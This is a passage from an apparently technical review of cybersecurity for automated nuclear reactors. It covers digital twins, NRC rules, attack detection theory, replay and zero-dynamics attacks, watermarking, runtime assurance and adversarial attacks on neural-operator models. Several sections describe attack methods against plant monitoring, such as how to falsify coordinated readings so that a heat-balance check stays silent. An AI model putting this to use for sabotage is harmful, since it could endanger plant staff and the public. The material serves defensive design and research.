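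In the attack on the physical part, an agent of a hostile state took a job at a sensor manufacturer and altered pressure sensors before delivery. The plant trusted the supplier and installed them without further checks. The sensors shifted their readings so gradually that the twin came to treat excessive pressure as normal, and components wore out early. When the pressure became critical, the sensors flooded the twin with messages so that it could not respond, and staff shut down the reactor.

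Part of this scenario has a precedent. Spirito and colleagues note that the instrument maker Yokogawa warned customers in 2019 that unauthorized sellers were offering counterfeit versions of its process sensors, which it called a serious safety risk. The warning is evidence that fake sensors reach the market, but not that anyone has used them to sabotage a plant.

The scenario with the worst outcome is the attack on the digital part. A hostile state gets into a cloud service, copies the digital twin and rehearses on the copy offline. It then feeds false data to the original twin, which cuts power to the cooling systems. An explosion damages the reactor vessel, and radioactive vapor escaped. This outcome requires a plant that lets the twin control power for cooling and has no independent safeguard. The study's proposed remedy is passive protection, such as analog interlocks that physically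 prevent dangerous combinations of actions and need neither a computer nor outside power. Even this study of highly automated reactors therefore draws on the argument for segregation.

In the communication scenario, attackers outside the fence jammed the plant's private wireless network. The twin lost its data, operators switched to manual control, and output fell temporarily. The plant withstood the attack because trained people were there to take over. A remote reactor with no staff would need another way to reach a safe state if its link failed.

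The harm in these stories depends more on how much the twin was allowed to do, and whether anything else could take over, than on the attacker's skill. Spirito and colleagues also identify some less obvious weaknesses. A twin holds an inventory of the plant and the logic that runs it, so a stolen copy gives an attacker a place to practice. If one vendor supplies both the plant's controls and its twin, a single flaw or corrupted update can affect both, and the twin no longer provides an independent check. Encryption may be too slow for some links, which leaves their traffic readable to an intruder.

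Each attack in the scenarios succeeds by assumption. The scenarios therefore show that a path from the attacker to the equipment could exist, which helps a designer who had not thought of it. They provide no evidence of how often such an attack would work or whether the proposed defenses would stop it.

### Designing from the worst outcome

Cyber-informed engineering gives designers a method for using such scenarios. They list the outcomes that the plant cannot tolerate, then identify which digital devices could cause them. If malicious commands could spin a turbine fast enough to break it, the engineer might fit a mechanical governor that cuts off the steam at a set speed. The governor would also protect against a software bug. Spirito and colleagues recommend applying the method from the first concept, when changes are most effective, through to decommissioning. VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research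 center for disarmament and nuclear security, likewise finds it easier to build security into new designs than to add it to existing plants.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much cyber-informed engineering covers. Spirito and colleagues say it addresses accidental digital failures, among other risks. In another report from the same month, Idaho National Laboratory (2023) warned that it and similar frameworks are valuable but may not consider all digital risks. This warning is plausible for learned models because, although an engineer can list the ways a relay fails, a model can fail on a combination of readings that nobody anticipated.

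Zero trust addresses intruders who are already inside a network. In a traditional network, a controller may accept a command because it came from a device on the same side of the firewall. Under zero trust, each device has to prove its identity and its right to make the request, wherever it sits on the network. According to Sandia National Laboratories, several advanced reactor designers are considering controls built on field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits an engineer configures for a particular job. These control systems may not support even basic authentication. Sandia has been working with a designer on secure elements, small protected chips that could supply it.

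Authentication would have stopped the intruders in Poland who logged in with default passwords, unless they could also steal a valid credential. It would not have stopped the imagined attack on the pressure sensors, because those sensors came from the approved supplier and could have passed authentication while reporting false pressures. Zero trust verifies who sent a message, so a plant still needs another way to check whether the message is true.

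### Why analysts cannot simulate every attack

There are too many possible attacks to run every one through a plant simulator. Suppose an intruder could take ten different actions, such as closing a valve, stopping a pump or freezing a reading. The order can matter, because closing a valve after a pump has stopped may do less damage than closing it while the pump is running. An intruder who takes all ten actions, once each, can do so in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1, or 3,628,800, different orders. At one minute per simulation, running them all would take almost seven years. Counting attacks that use only some of the ten actions raises the total to about 9.9 million.

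In general, n actions have n! possible orders, where n! (n factorial) is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Adding computers helps only when there are few actions: a thousand machines could finish the ten-action case in under three days, but would need about 2,500 years for 15 actions. A real plant has far more than 15 devices, and an attacker can also vary the time between actions.

Sandia's tiered analysis rules out some attacks before analysts have to simulate them. Maccarone, James and colleagues argue in *An Efficient Graded Approach for the Design of Secure Instrumentation and Control* (2023) that prescriptive cybersecurity can be cumbersome and costly, particularly for advanced reactors. In the tiered approach, analysts first assume an attacker who can command every digital device and is limited only by the plant's physical design. If the worst result is tolerable, they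 can stop. For the remaining attacks, they look for ways to deny access, such as removing a network connection. They study active defenses, such as detection and response, only for attacks that neither step rules out. These defenses would prevent the attacker from completing the attack.

If the physics of the plant makes six of the ten actions harmless in every combination, only four remain to be analyzed, and the number of possible orders falls from more than 3.6 million to 24. But if an error in the plant model makes a dangerous action look harmless, all later analysis will omit the attacks that use it.

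Desk studies of this kind can show which pathways exist, which outcomes they lead to, and whether the design has a defense for each, but not whether the defense works. An analyst can record that a detector covers a spoofed flow reading, but has to attack the detector to learn how often it catches the spoofing.

### The rule for existing US plants

The main US requirement is section 73.54 of the NRC's regulations, which dates from 2009. It requires power plants to provide "high assurance" that they have protected their digital systems against cyberattack, up to the level of threat that the NRC defines for plant security. It covers systems for safety, physical security and emergency response, along with support equipment whose failure would affect them. Plants must identify these systems, protect them in several layers, and be able to detect, respond to and recover from an attack.

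Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one way to comply. Applicants may use another if they convince the NRC that it is as good. The guide sorts equipment into five security levels, from 0 to 4, and places safety and physical security systems at level 4. Data may flow from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2, but not back, and a device at a lower level may not start communication with one at a higher level.

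These provisions segregate level 4 equipment from less protected networks. A plant can easily send readings out to a learned model on its business network, as Limerick and others do. But a model that sends commands back to level 4 equipment must also be at level 4, under the strictest controls. Similarly, a remote control center could follow the guide only if the center and its link to the plant were treated as part of the protected level. A panel at the American Nuclear Society (2024) observed that the current rules typically lead plants to rely heavily on hardened boundaries to keep adversaries away from safety systems.

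The rule does not cover the reactors where developers are trying the boldest ideas. It applies to nuclear power plants, so it excludes university research reactors such as PUR-1. It also does not cover the four microreactors that reached criticality by July 2026, because they operated under Department of Energy authorization rather than NRC licenses.

### The rule for advanced reactors

In March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, an optional licensing route for new reactors. Its announcement (NRC, 2026) describes "graded" security requirements, which grow stricter as the possible harm increases, and flexibility based on risk analysis. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, the rule allows for smaller crews and remote operation, and a new section, 73.110, bases cybersecurity requirements on the possible consequences of an attack.

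The version of section 73.110 that the NRC proposed in 2024 required a plant's cybersecurity program to match the potential consequences of an attack. It covered attacks on the systems that guard the site and attacks that could disable digital equipment needed to prevent a large release of radioactive material, judged against a reference dose of 25 rem to a person at the site boundary. The draft of the companion guidance, Regulatory Guide 5.96, works from the whole facility down to individual systems, much as Sandia's tiers do.

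Under such a rule, the physics of the reactor can replace some digital security. If a microreactor's fuel would contain its radioactive material even with an attacker in control of every computer on site, the developer could justify a light cybersecurity program and embed learned models without defending each one as a safety system. This is the most convincing form of inherent security, and it comes from the fuel and the cooling rather than the software. However, the developer has to prove the physics, and a measure based on radiation dose does not cover whether the reactor keeps supplying electricity. A town that depends on the reactor would have to write its own reliability requirements into a contract.

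Two further NRC proposals followed in the summer of 2026. The July licensing package would change requirements at almost every stage of a plant's life, from design approval to decommissioning, according to the NRC (2026). Power Magazine lists the package's subjects as construction, design changes, siting, emergency preparedness, license renewal, quality assurance, decommissioning funds and fuel. Cybersecurity is not on the list, so the package seems unlikely to change sections 73.54 or 73.110 directly. The quality assurance changes could still affect how a developer documents a learned model.

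A separate proposal on security matters more here. It would replace decades-old prescriptive requirements for security and fitness for duty with a performance-based framework, according to Nuclear News' *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026). Plants would have to achieve a required result rather than take prescribed measures. This would suit designers of embedded intelligence, who could offer a new defense in place of a standard one. It would also increase the demand for evidence, because an inspector can see whether a plant has installed a diode but cannot as easily check that a learned detector achieves the required result.

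### Official guidance on AI

Guidance written specifically for AI is more general. A joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) sets out high-level principles for people who develop, review or deploy AI in nuclear facilities, with the aim of keeping those facilities safe and secure. The paper gives developers in the three countries a common starting point, but it is not a regulation.

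In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, in any industry. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, decide whether each use is justified, set up governance and testing, keep human oversight, and ensure the system can fail safely. Asking whether AI is needed is consistent with the case for segregation. Human oversight is harder to maintain at a remote reactor, where the person overseeing the system may be hundreds of miles away and dependent on the same network the attacker is using.

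The two documents state principles but do not set thresholds that a system must meet. A developer who wants a learned model to help control a reactor still has to agree with the regulator on how many attacks the model must detect, how many false alarms are acceptable, and how long the plant must stay safe after the model fails.

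## What theory says can be detected and guaranteed

A regulator needs to know which attacks can be detected at all before deciding how many a detector must catch. Control theory, the mathematics of feedback between sensors and actuators, can show this for simplified plants. A theorem covers every attack that fits its assumptions, not just those researchers have tried in experiments. However, a real reactor may not fit those assumptions.

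### Residuals and alarms

Theorists usually start with a linear model, in which doubling a cause doubles its effect. Time advances in steps numbered k:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + v(k)

The state x lists the quantities that determine what the plant does next, such as the neutron level and the temperatures of the fuel and coolant. The input u lists the commands to rods, pumps and valves, and y lists the sensor readings. A, B and C are matrices (grids of numbers) that engineers obtain from physics or test data. A describes how the state changes without commands, B how commands change it, and C how the sensor readings depend on it. The terms w and v represent random noise in the plant and the sensors, respectively.

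A computer that holds these matrices can predict each reading before it arrives. The residual is the actual reading minus the predicted one, r(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k), where x̂(k) is the predicted state. The prediction usually comes from a Kalman filter, which corrects its estimate after every reading and makes smaller corrections if the sensors are noisy. If the filter predicts a coolant temperature of 300°C and its residuals normally have a standard deviation of 0.5°C, a reading of 302°C is four standard deviations off. Noise alone would produce a residual that large about once in 16,000 readings.

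An alarm sounds when the residual passes a threshold. If engineers set the threshold at three standard deviations, noise will cross it 0.27 percent of the time, or about 230 times a day at one reading a second. They can do better by combining readings. The chi-square detector, which Liu, Mo and Johansson describe in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, squares each residual, divides it by its normal variance and adds the results over a window. With one sensor and a window of ten readings, the total averages 10 in normal operation and exceeds 18.3 in 5 percent of windows. A lasting offset of one standard deviation, which would be hard to see in a single reading, raises the average to 20.

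Engineers first used residuals to find faults, often with a separate residual for each way the plant could fail. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) points out that using separate residuals becomes impractical against an attacker, who may falsify any combination of sensors. With twenty sensors, there are more than a million such combinations.

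### Why a replay can look normal

In a replay attack, the filter's prediction goes wrong along with the readings. The filter corrects its estimate toward the recorded readings, and the controller calculates its commands from that estimate. Within a few steps, both are repeating what they did when the attacker made the recording, so the prediction matches the recorded readings about as well as it did the first time. The noise in the recording is also genuine, so its statistics look right.

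Each step multiplies the gap between the filter's current prediction and its prediction at the same point in the original recording by (A + BL)(I − KC). Here L describes how strongly the controller reacts to the estimated state, K how strongly the filter reacts to a residual, and I is the identity matrix, which acts like the number 1. In a plant with a single state, A + BL might be 0.8 and KC might be 0.5, so the multiplier is 0.4 and a gap of 10°C shrinks to 0.1°C after five steps.

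When the gap shrinks toward zero like this, the chance of an alarm during the attack falls to the ordinary false-alarm rate, according to Liu and colleagues. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) calls the chi-square detector "completely useless" in that case. If the multiplier makes the gap grow instead, a long enough replay will trigger the alarm.

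A replay attacker needs to be able to record readings and later substitute them for live ones, but doesn't need a model of the plant, as Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025) note in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*. The attack works best in steady operation. If operators trip the reactor while an attacker replays readings from full power, a model that receives the trip command will predict a steep fall in power, and the residual between its prediction and the replayed readings will be large. The learned replay detectors tested on PUR-1 data also look for readings that are no longer consistent with one another.

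### Checking one reading against others

Analytical redundancy means checking one measurement against others through a physical law that links them. For example, in the heat balance described above, 100 kg/s of water warming by 10 K carries 4.2 MW. If an attacker understates the temperature rise by 2 K, the balance gives 3.36 MW while the neutron detectors still indicate 4.2 MW, leaving a residual of 0.84 MW.

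Raising the flow reading to 125 kg/s as well brings the residual to zero, because 125 × 8 equals 100 × 10, even though the two readings are now wrong by 25 and 20 percent.

Even one false reading can go undetected if its error is small. Suppose the flow and temperature-rise readings each have a standard error of 1 percent and the neutron reading has one of 2 percent. If these errors are independent, they combine to about 2.4 percent, or 0.10 MW. If the alarm threshold is three times that, an attacker could understate the temperature rise by about 0.7 K indefinitely. A lower threshold would limit the attacker to a smaller error but cause more false alarms.

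The heat balance also cannot show which reading is false. A false flow reading of 80 kg/s with the true temperature rise of 10 K gives 3.36 MW too, so the residual is the same whether the attacker changed the flow reading or the temperature reading. A second relation, such as the one between pump speed and flow, could distinguish the two cases. Argonne's diagnostic tool PRO-AID combines many such relations.

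Adding sensors therefore helps only if the attacker has to break into something else to falsify them. If all three readings in the heat balance pass through one controller, a single intrusion is enough to falsify them all. Wiring the neutron detector to the monitor by a separate route, with electronics from a different supplier, would force the attacker to make a second intrusion.

### Attacks that no monitor can detect

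Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out which attacks no monitor could detect. They assumed a linear plant and a monitor with an exact model of it. Their attacker also has the model, knows the plant's complete state at every moment and has unlimited computing power. They call an attack undetectable if the plant could have produced exactly the same readings without an attack, starting from some other state. No algorithm can distinguish the two cases, because the data would be identical.

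A heat balance compares readings from a single moment. It can expose a false reading, but it cannot detect an attack that changes the plant and leaves the sensors alone, because true readings always agree with each other. A monitor that also checks how the readings change over time can detect many such attacks. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that this monitor misses an attack only if the attack acts purely through the plant's zero dynamics, which are movements of the internal state that leave every reading unchanged.

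For example, if two equal streams of coolant mix before they reach the only thermometer, an attacker could warm one by 5 K and cool the other by 5 K without changing the mixed temperature. No analysis of that thermometer's readings could reveal the attack. A second thermometer on either stream would reveal it, unless the attacker could falsify that thermometer's readings.

Before building anything, designers can use this theorem to search the plant model for the smallest set of sensors and components that would let an attacker stay undetected, then add instruments where the set is small. Identifying which components an attacker has taken over is harder than detecting the attack. If some undetectable attack uses four components, two different attacks on two components each can produce the same readings, and the monitor cannot distinguish them. The search also takes a lot of computing. For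 a model with 50 states and sensors, ruling out this ambiguity for pairs of components can take 230,300 tests.

The theorem assumes an attacker who knows more than a real one would, which makes the result pessimistic. But it also ignores noise, which makes the result optimistic, because Pasqualetti and colleagues note that an attacker can also hide by injecting a signal that resembles a plant's normal noise. The assumption that the plant is linear could favor either the attacker or the defender. A reactor is roughly linear near one power level but not during startup or a trip, so an attack planned for full power may fail as soon as the power changes, and the monitor's model may fail too.

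One response is to make the plant harder to model. In *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues proposed coupling the plant to an extra process whose behavior keeps changing according to a secret random sequence. They simulated this on four connected water tanks, adding four states and two sensors. An attacker who knew the sequence could change the water levels and stay hidden, but one who knew only its statistics was easy to detect. *Zero Dynamics Attack Detection and Isolation in Cyber-Physical Systems with Event-triggered Communication* (2025) also uses auxiliary systems to expose attacks of this kind. In a reactor, any physical addition would need its own maintenance and safety review, so an extra thermometer would probably often be the cheaper fix.

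### Recovering the true state

A plant under attack may need to keep running, so its controller needs the true state as well as an alarm. Fawzi and colleagues proved that the true state can be recovered in general only if the attacker has corrupted fewer than half of the sensors. If two of four thermometers in the same water show 300°C and the other two show 310°C, the attacker could have falsified either pair, and the readings alone can't show which. With five thermometers, two of them falsified, the true temperature is the one that at least three show.

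Most sensors in a plant measure different things, so the general condition is stricter than a simple majority. A monitor can correct q false sensors only if every pair of plant states would eventually produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. If two states differed on only 2q sensors, an attacker could falsify q of them, leaving q readings that match one state and q that match the other.

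Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all linear systems allow a monitor to correct the largest possible number of false sensors, which is four out of nine. "Almost all" refers to matrices with arbitrary entries, but a plant's matrices depend on its design, so a reactor may be an exception. If only three of a reactor's sensors respond to a change in fuel temperature, the monitor can correct only one false sensor, however many other sensors the plant has.

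The proof assumes an exact model and sensors without noise. The attacker can falsify readings by any amount, but the set of corrupted sensors is assumed to stay the same. Assuming a fixed set is reasonable if breaking into another device takes much longer than estimating the state, but less so if one stolen password gives access to all of them.

The ideal method looks for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the data, but the computation can grow exponentially with the number of sensors. Fawzi and colleagues replaced it with a method that minimizes the total disagreement between the readings and the estimated state, which a computer can do efficiently. For a single round of readings from several thermometers in the same water, this means taking the median. In more complicated plants, it may correct fewer false sensors than the ideal method.

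They also consider a plant where the controller beside the reactor uses wired sensors that an attacker cannot reach, while a distant control center receives readings over a vulnerable network. If the local controller can influence every part of the state, engineers can tune it so that the center can correct the maximum number of false readings, while keeping almost complete freedom over how quickly the plant settles. A remote microreactor could benefit from this if attackers really cannot reach its local wiring.

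### Watermarking the commands

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defense against replay attacks in 2009. The controller adds a small secret random signal, the watermark, to each command, and a model predicts the readings that should result. Recorded readings don't match these predictions because they contain the response to an old watermark instead of the current one.

The single-state plant with the multiplier of 0.4 shows how strong the watermark has to be. In units where the residual normally has a variance of 1 and a command of one unit moves the reading by one unit, a watermark with variance q adds 2q / (1 − 0.4²) to the variance of the residual during a replay. The factor of 2 appears because the residual contains both the new watermark and the old one. If q is 0.42, the added variance is 1, and the average chi-square total over ten readings rises from 10 to 20, above the alarm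 threshold of 18.3. The watermark's standard deviation is then 0.65, about two-thirds that of the normal residual.

A signal of that size disturbs the plant. Engineers often measure control quality by a penalty that combines how far the plant strays from its target with how hard the actuators work. Doubling the watermark's variance doubles both the penalty it adds and the extra residual during a replay, according to Liu and colleagues. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, therefore looked for the watermark that gives the best chance of detection for a given loss of control quality. In Weerakkody and colleagues' simulation of water tanks, a watermark that raised the penalty by 30 percent exposed a replay at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

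A watermark on the control rods would keep their drives making small movements and wear them out sooner. Coolant temperature responds slowly, so a fast, weak signal would barely change it. A pump or a valve might be a better place for the watermark, but that would need testing on real equipment. Vasili and colleagues criticize earlier work on replay attacks, including watermarking, for relying mostly on synthetic data with simple noise, or on linear models that may miss some of a plant's behavior.

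Watermarking is much weaker against an attacker who has a good plant model. If the attacker can also read the commands, they can calculate the correct response to each watermark and send that. Even without reading the commands, they can use an attack that would be undetectable without the watermark. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that no secret signal can expose such an attack in a linear plant, because the plant's responses to the watermark and to the attack add together. Watermarking catches replays because a replay removes the response to the current watermark, but a more sophisticated attack would leave that response in place.

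*Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Satchidanandan and Kumar, gives a more encouraging result for a narrower threat. It considers a linear plant with one input and one output, where the sensor may be malicious but the actuator is honest. If the actuator adds a random signal that the sensor cannot predict, the sensor cannot distort its readings significantly without being detected. This is consistent with the result of Pasqualetti and colleagues, because their attacker can manipulate the plant as well as misreport its state.

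### Covert cognizance

Hany Abdel-Khalik and Arvind Sundaram of Purdue University put the secret in the plant's data instead of its commands, a method they call covert cognizance. In *Embedding Intelligence in Industrial Systems*, Sundaram describes hiding information about the reactor's power in the steam generator's water and steam level measurements. If an attacker falsifies the power reading, it no longer matches the hidden copy. The system can then recover the true value from the copy and continue to operate.

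The hidden copy is stored in small variations, mostly noise, that do not affect the controller. In principle this avoids the main drawback of watermarking, because the rods and pumps receive the same commands as before. Sundaram, Abdel-Khalik and Roberson (2022) demonstrated the method on a computer model of a small modular reactor under changing conditions, in *Data recovery via covert cognizance for unattended operational resilience*. They report that it did not affect operation, that pattern-recognition methods could not find the hidden data, and that the system recovered falsified readings.

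Purdue's broader claims are very strong. *Covert Cognizance*, from the university's security research center CERIAS, describes detection as deterministic and compares the security to that of a one-time pad, a cipher that is unbreakable if its random key stays secret and is never reused. Purdue University's *Purdue researchers create ‘self-aware’ algorithm to ward off hacking attempts* says the system would immediately detect false data even from an attacker with a perfect duplicate of the plant model.

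That kind of attacker is worth taking seriously because Purdue's own reactor now has a digital twin. Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* that it combines models of neutron behavior and heat flow and keeps pace with the plant over a full operating cycle. Someone who stole a comparable twin could generate false readings that obey the physics, but could not use it to predict the hidden data, which Purdue generates from random hardware noise. The claim is sound to that extent. A simple replay should also fail, because the hidden data keep changing.

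However, a one-time pad keeps a message secret but does not stop anyone from altering it. Suppose the steam generator signal carries the reactor power plus a secret random number, such as 4.2 + 7.1 = 11.3. An attacker who sees only 11.3 cannot work out the power. But an attacker who already knows the power from a good plant model, and knows how the signal carries the sum, can subtract 0.8 to make the receiver decode 3.4, without learning the 7.1. Purdue's method also randomizes how it embeds the data, which may prevent this, but that protection comes from the embedding, not the pad. Standard cryptography solves the problem with a message authentication code, a short tag calculated from the message and a secret key. An attacker who changes the message cannot calculate the new tag without the key.

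The receiver also needs a secret to check the data. That secret has to be stored on a device in the plant, where an intruder might read it or switch off the check. Hidden data can protect a reading only after the system has embedded them in it. If someone heats a thermometer, or sabotages it at the factory, the system will protect a false temperature. Weerakkody and colleagues make the same point about encryption.

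The claim of no impact also depends on which programs use the data. Small variations in a steam generator signal may not affect a controller, but they would affect a learned model that uses them to diagnose wear. A plant that used both would have to check that one did not interfere with the other.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance hands control to a simple, checked controller when the plant nears a safety limit. This restricts the damage a learned controller can do without requiring anyone to detect an attack. In the common Simplex design, a monitor checks the plant's state and triggers the switch. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority, because the learned controller can propose any action but can carry it out only if the monitor allows it. A related technique, shielding, keeps the learned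 controller in control but blocks or modifies its unsafe commands.

The switching rule depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the safe controller can still keep the plant within its limits. Suppose power must stay below 110 percent, no controller can raise it faster than 1 percentage point a second, and the safe controller needs two seconds to stop a rise. Power could climb 2 points after the switch, so the recoverable region ends at 108 percent. If the monitor checks once a second, power could climb another point between checks, so the monitor has to switch at 107 percent.

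Switching back also needs a rule, because two controllers that are each stable can still make the plant unstable if control passes rapidly between them. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the safe controller to run for a minimum time, long enough for the system to settle, before the other controller can return.

A cautious safe controller has a small recoverable region, which limits how useful the learned controller can be. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that enlarges this region by choosing among several safe controllers according to the situation. The method kept mobile robots safe under a controller trained by imitation while the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

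The safe controller may also act too slowly. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, note that existing backup controller designs set no deadline for the correction. A controller guaranteed to cool the fuel eventually could still let it overheat first. Broken equipment can also change how the plant behaves and invalidate the original design, according to Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha in *RSimplex*. If a coolant pump jams at half speed, the recoverable region shrinks, but the monitor may keep using the old boundary.

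False readings can defeat the guarantee even when every program works as designed. Suppose an attacker lowers the power reading by 2 points in the example above. When the reading reaches 107 percent and the monitor switches, the true power is 109 percent and can climb to 111 before the safe controller stops it. In a replay attack, the reading might stay at 100 percent and the monitor would never switch. Raising the reading would make the safe controller take over unnecessarily, which could leave a remote town without electricity.

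The University of Illinois' *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* describes running ordinary software and security-critical software in separate environments on the same processor. This makes it harder for malware in one environment to reach the other, but it does not ensure that the sensor readings are accurate.

A designer can restore part of the guarantee by adding analytical redundancy. If independent checks would catch any error in the power reading larger than 2 points, the monitor can switch at 105 percent instead of 107, and the limit holds again. This works only if the attacker cannot also falsify the readings used in those checks. The last line of defense should need as few readings as possible. Dropping the control rods needs none once the trip has begun, but the core still produces decay heat, so the plant also needs cooling that works without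 the compromised sensors.

### Proofs about neural controllers

Engineers would depend less on a monitor if they could prove that a neural network never gives a dangerous command. Formal verification is an attempt to prove this for every input in a chosen range, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried.

For example, suppose a tiny network takes two readings, a and b, each between 0 and 1. One artificial neuron outputs a − b, or zero if that is negative. Another outputs b − a, or zero if that is negative. The network adds the two outputs to make a command, which must never exceed 1.5. A quick method finds the range of each neuron separately. Each output can reach 1, so this method proves only that the command is at most 2, which is too weak to show that the limit holds. But the two outputs can never both be positive. A verifier that checks the cases a ≥ b and a < b separately can prove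 that the command is at most 1 in both, which is within the limit.

Each neuron of this type can double the number of cases. Ten neurons have up to 1,024 combinations and a thousand can have too many to list, so practical tools use quick bounds where possible and split cases only when necessary. The small models that fit on edge hardware are easier to verify because they have fewer cases to check.

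Limiting each command does not guarantee that the reactor stays safe, because a series of acceptable commands can still lead to a dangerous state. The verifier has to combine the network with a model of the plant and calculate every state the combined system could reach. Each step of the calculation starts from an approximate set of states and makes it a little larger. After enough steps, the set may include dangerous states that the plant could never reach, and the proof fails even though the controller is safe.

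Recent research on runtime assurance mostly proves properties of the backup controller rather than the learned one. Jäger and colleagues certify the regions where their safe controllers work and leave the learned controller uncertified. Adhikary and Dey design their backup for systems that switch between several linear modes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* also relies on a verified safe controller to take over from the learned one. This focus makes sense for a reactor because a backup's job, like a trip system's, is simple enough to specify exactly.

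A proof about the learned controller can help against modest spoofing. Engineers can set the verifier to check every reading within, say, 2 percent of the true value. A successful proof covers any spoofing within that margin, but not larger errors, and it applies only to the exact network the verifier examined. A single bit flip in the stored parameters creates a different network, so the plant also needs a check that the chip is still running the verified one.

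## Computer experiments on learned models

Most learned models are too large or too loosely specified for the proofs described above, so researchers attack them on a computer and measure how much their errors grow. They can repeat these tests thousands of times without risk to a plant. But the results cover only the attacks the researchers tried, mostly on simulated plants.

### Attacking a model of a heat exchanger

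A digital twin often has to estimate quantities that no sensor measures, such as the flow at every point inside a heat exchanger. An ordinary simulation of that flow can take up to 90 minutes, which is too slow for live use. A neural operator is a neural network trained to predict the whole flow from the conditions at its edges, and each prediction takes a few milliseconds. In a common design, DeepONet, one part of the network turns those conditions into a list of numbers b₁, b₂, …, and another part turns a location into a list t₁, t₂, …. The prediction for that location is the sum b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + …. Every location shares the same b values, so one false input can change the predicted flow everywhere.

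Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues at the University of Illinois attacked four neural operators that modeled the same heat exchanger (*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, 2026). They ran 1,546 conventional simulations, trained the models on 1,236 and kept 310 for testing. Each model's 102 inputs were the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat entering through the wall at 100 points. From these, it predicted the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points. The models' errors on unaltered test cases were between 1.3 and 1.5 percent.

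The attacker could falsify 1, 3, 5 or 10 inputs. Each false value had to lie within one standard deviation of that input's average in the training data, so it was a value the plant might really report. The attacker could query the model as often as necessary but could not inspect its internal workings. For each test case, a search program looked for the false values that moved the prediction furthest.

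Roy and colleagues measured an attack's error as the distance it moved the prediction, divided by the size of the clean prediction. If the clean prediction for two points is 3 and 4, its size is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A false input that changes the second predicted value to 6 moves the prediction by 2, an error of 40 percent. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which an attack pushed the error past a threshold, and the largest error for each model.

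| Model | 1 input, error over 20% | 1 input, error over 30% | 3 inputs, error over 30% | 10 inputs, error over 30% | 10 inputs, error over 40% | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 55.8 | 9.4 | 13.1 | 36.1 | 0 | 38.3% |
| NOMAD | 54.2 | 8.6 | 22.6 | 62.3 | 17.1 | 47.7% |
| POD-DeepONet | 71.3 | 24.5 | 25.2 | 29.6 | 0 | 37.0% |
| S-DeepONet | 51.9 | 17.1 | 94.5 | 100 | 99.0 | 62.8% |

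Altering a single input out of 102 (0.98 percent) never raised the error above 40 percent. Larger errors required at least three false inputs, or about 3 percent of the total. According to the study's summary, however, altering fewer than 1 percent of the inputs raised errors to between 37 and 63 percent.

Random changes rarely did this much damage. Roy and colleagues tried 50 random sets of false values on each test case, with the same limits on their number and range. The random values exceeded the 30 percent threshold in at most 8.7 percent of cases. For S-DeepONet with three false inputs, the success rate was 1.0 percent, compared with 94.5 percent for the deliberate search. There are 171,700 ways to choose three inputs out of 102, and if only a few of those combinations do serious harm, a random choice will rarely find one. These results are reassuring about ordinary sensor drift, but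 a broken sensor can also stick at zero or at the top of its scale, outside the tested range.

### Why the models differed

Roy and colleagues explain the differences partly by how sensitive a prediction is to each input and how many inputs share that influence. They calculate an effective number of sensitive inputs by squaring the sum of the sensitivities and dividing by the sum of their squares. Two inputs with sensitivities of 3 and 1 give (3 + 1)² / (3² + 1²) = 1.6, while 100 equally sensitive inputs give 100.

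The effective number was 1.0 for POD-DeepONet, 4.4 for S-DeepONet and about 32 for MIMONet and NOMAD. Average sensitivity rose in the same order, from 0.0003 for POD-DeepONet to 0.0008 for S-DeepONet and about 0.0023 for the other two.

The strength of a typical sensitive input can be estimated roughly by multiplying the average sensitivity by 102 inputs and dividing by the effective number. It is about 0.030 for POD-DeepONet, 0.019 for S-DeepONet and 0.007 for MIMONet and NOMAD, the same order as their single-input success rates at the 30 percent threshold. An attacker with three inputs can use three strong ones against S-DeepONet, for a total of about 0.056, but still only one against POD-DeepONet. This is consistent with the table, where S-DeepONet's success rate rises from 17.1 to 94.5 percent and POD-DeepONet's barely changes.

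The structure of the output may also matter. POD-DeepONet builds each predicted field from 32 fixed patterns taken from the training data. Roy and colleagues argue that this caps the error, because even a bad prediction must be a mixture of those patterns. The evidence for the cap is weaker than for the other two factors. MIMONet has no such restriction, yet its largest error was almost the same. Having only one sensitive input would also by itself explain why extra false inputs added so little error. S-DeepONet has no cap either, and it reads the heating values in sequence while updating a running summary, so one false value can affect every number calculated from that summary.

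### What a statistical check missed

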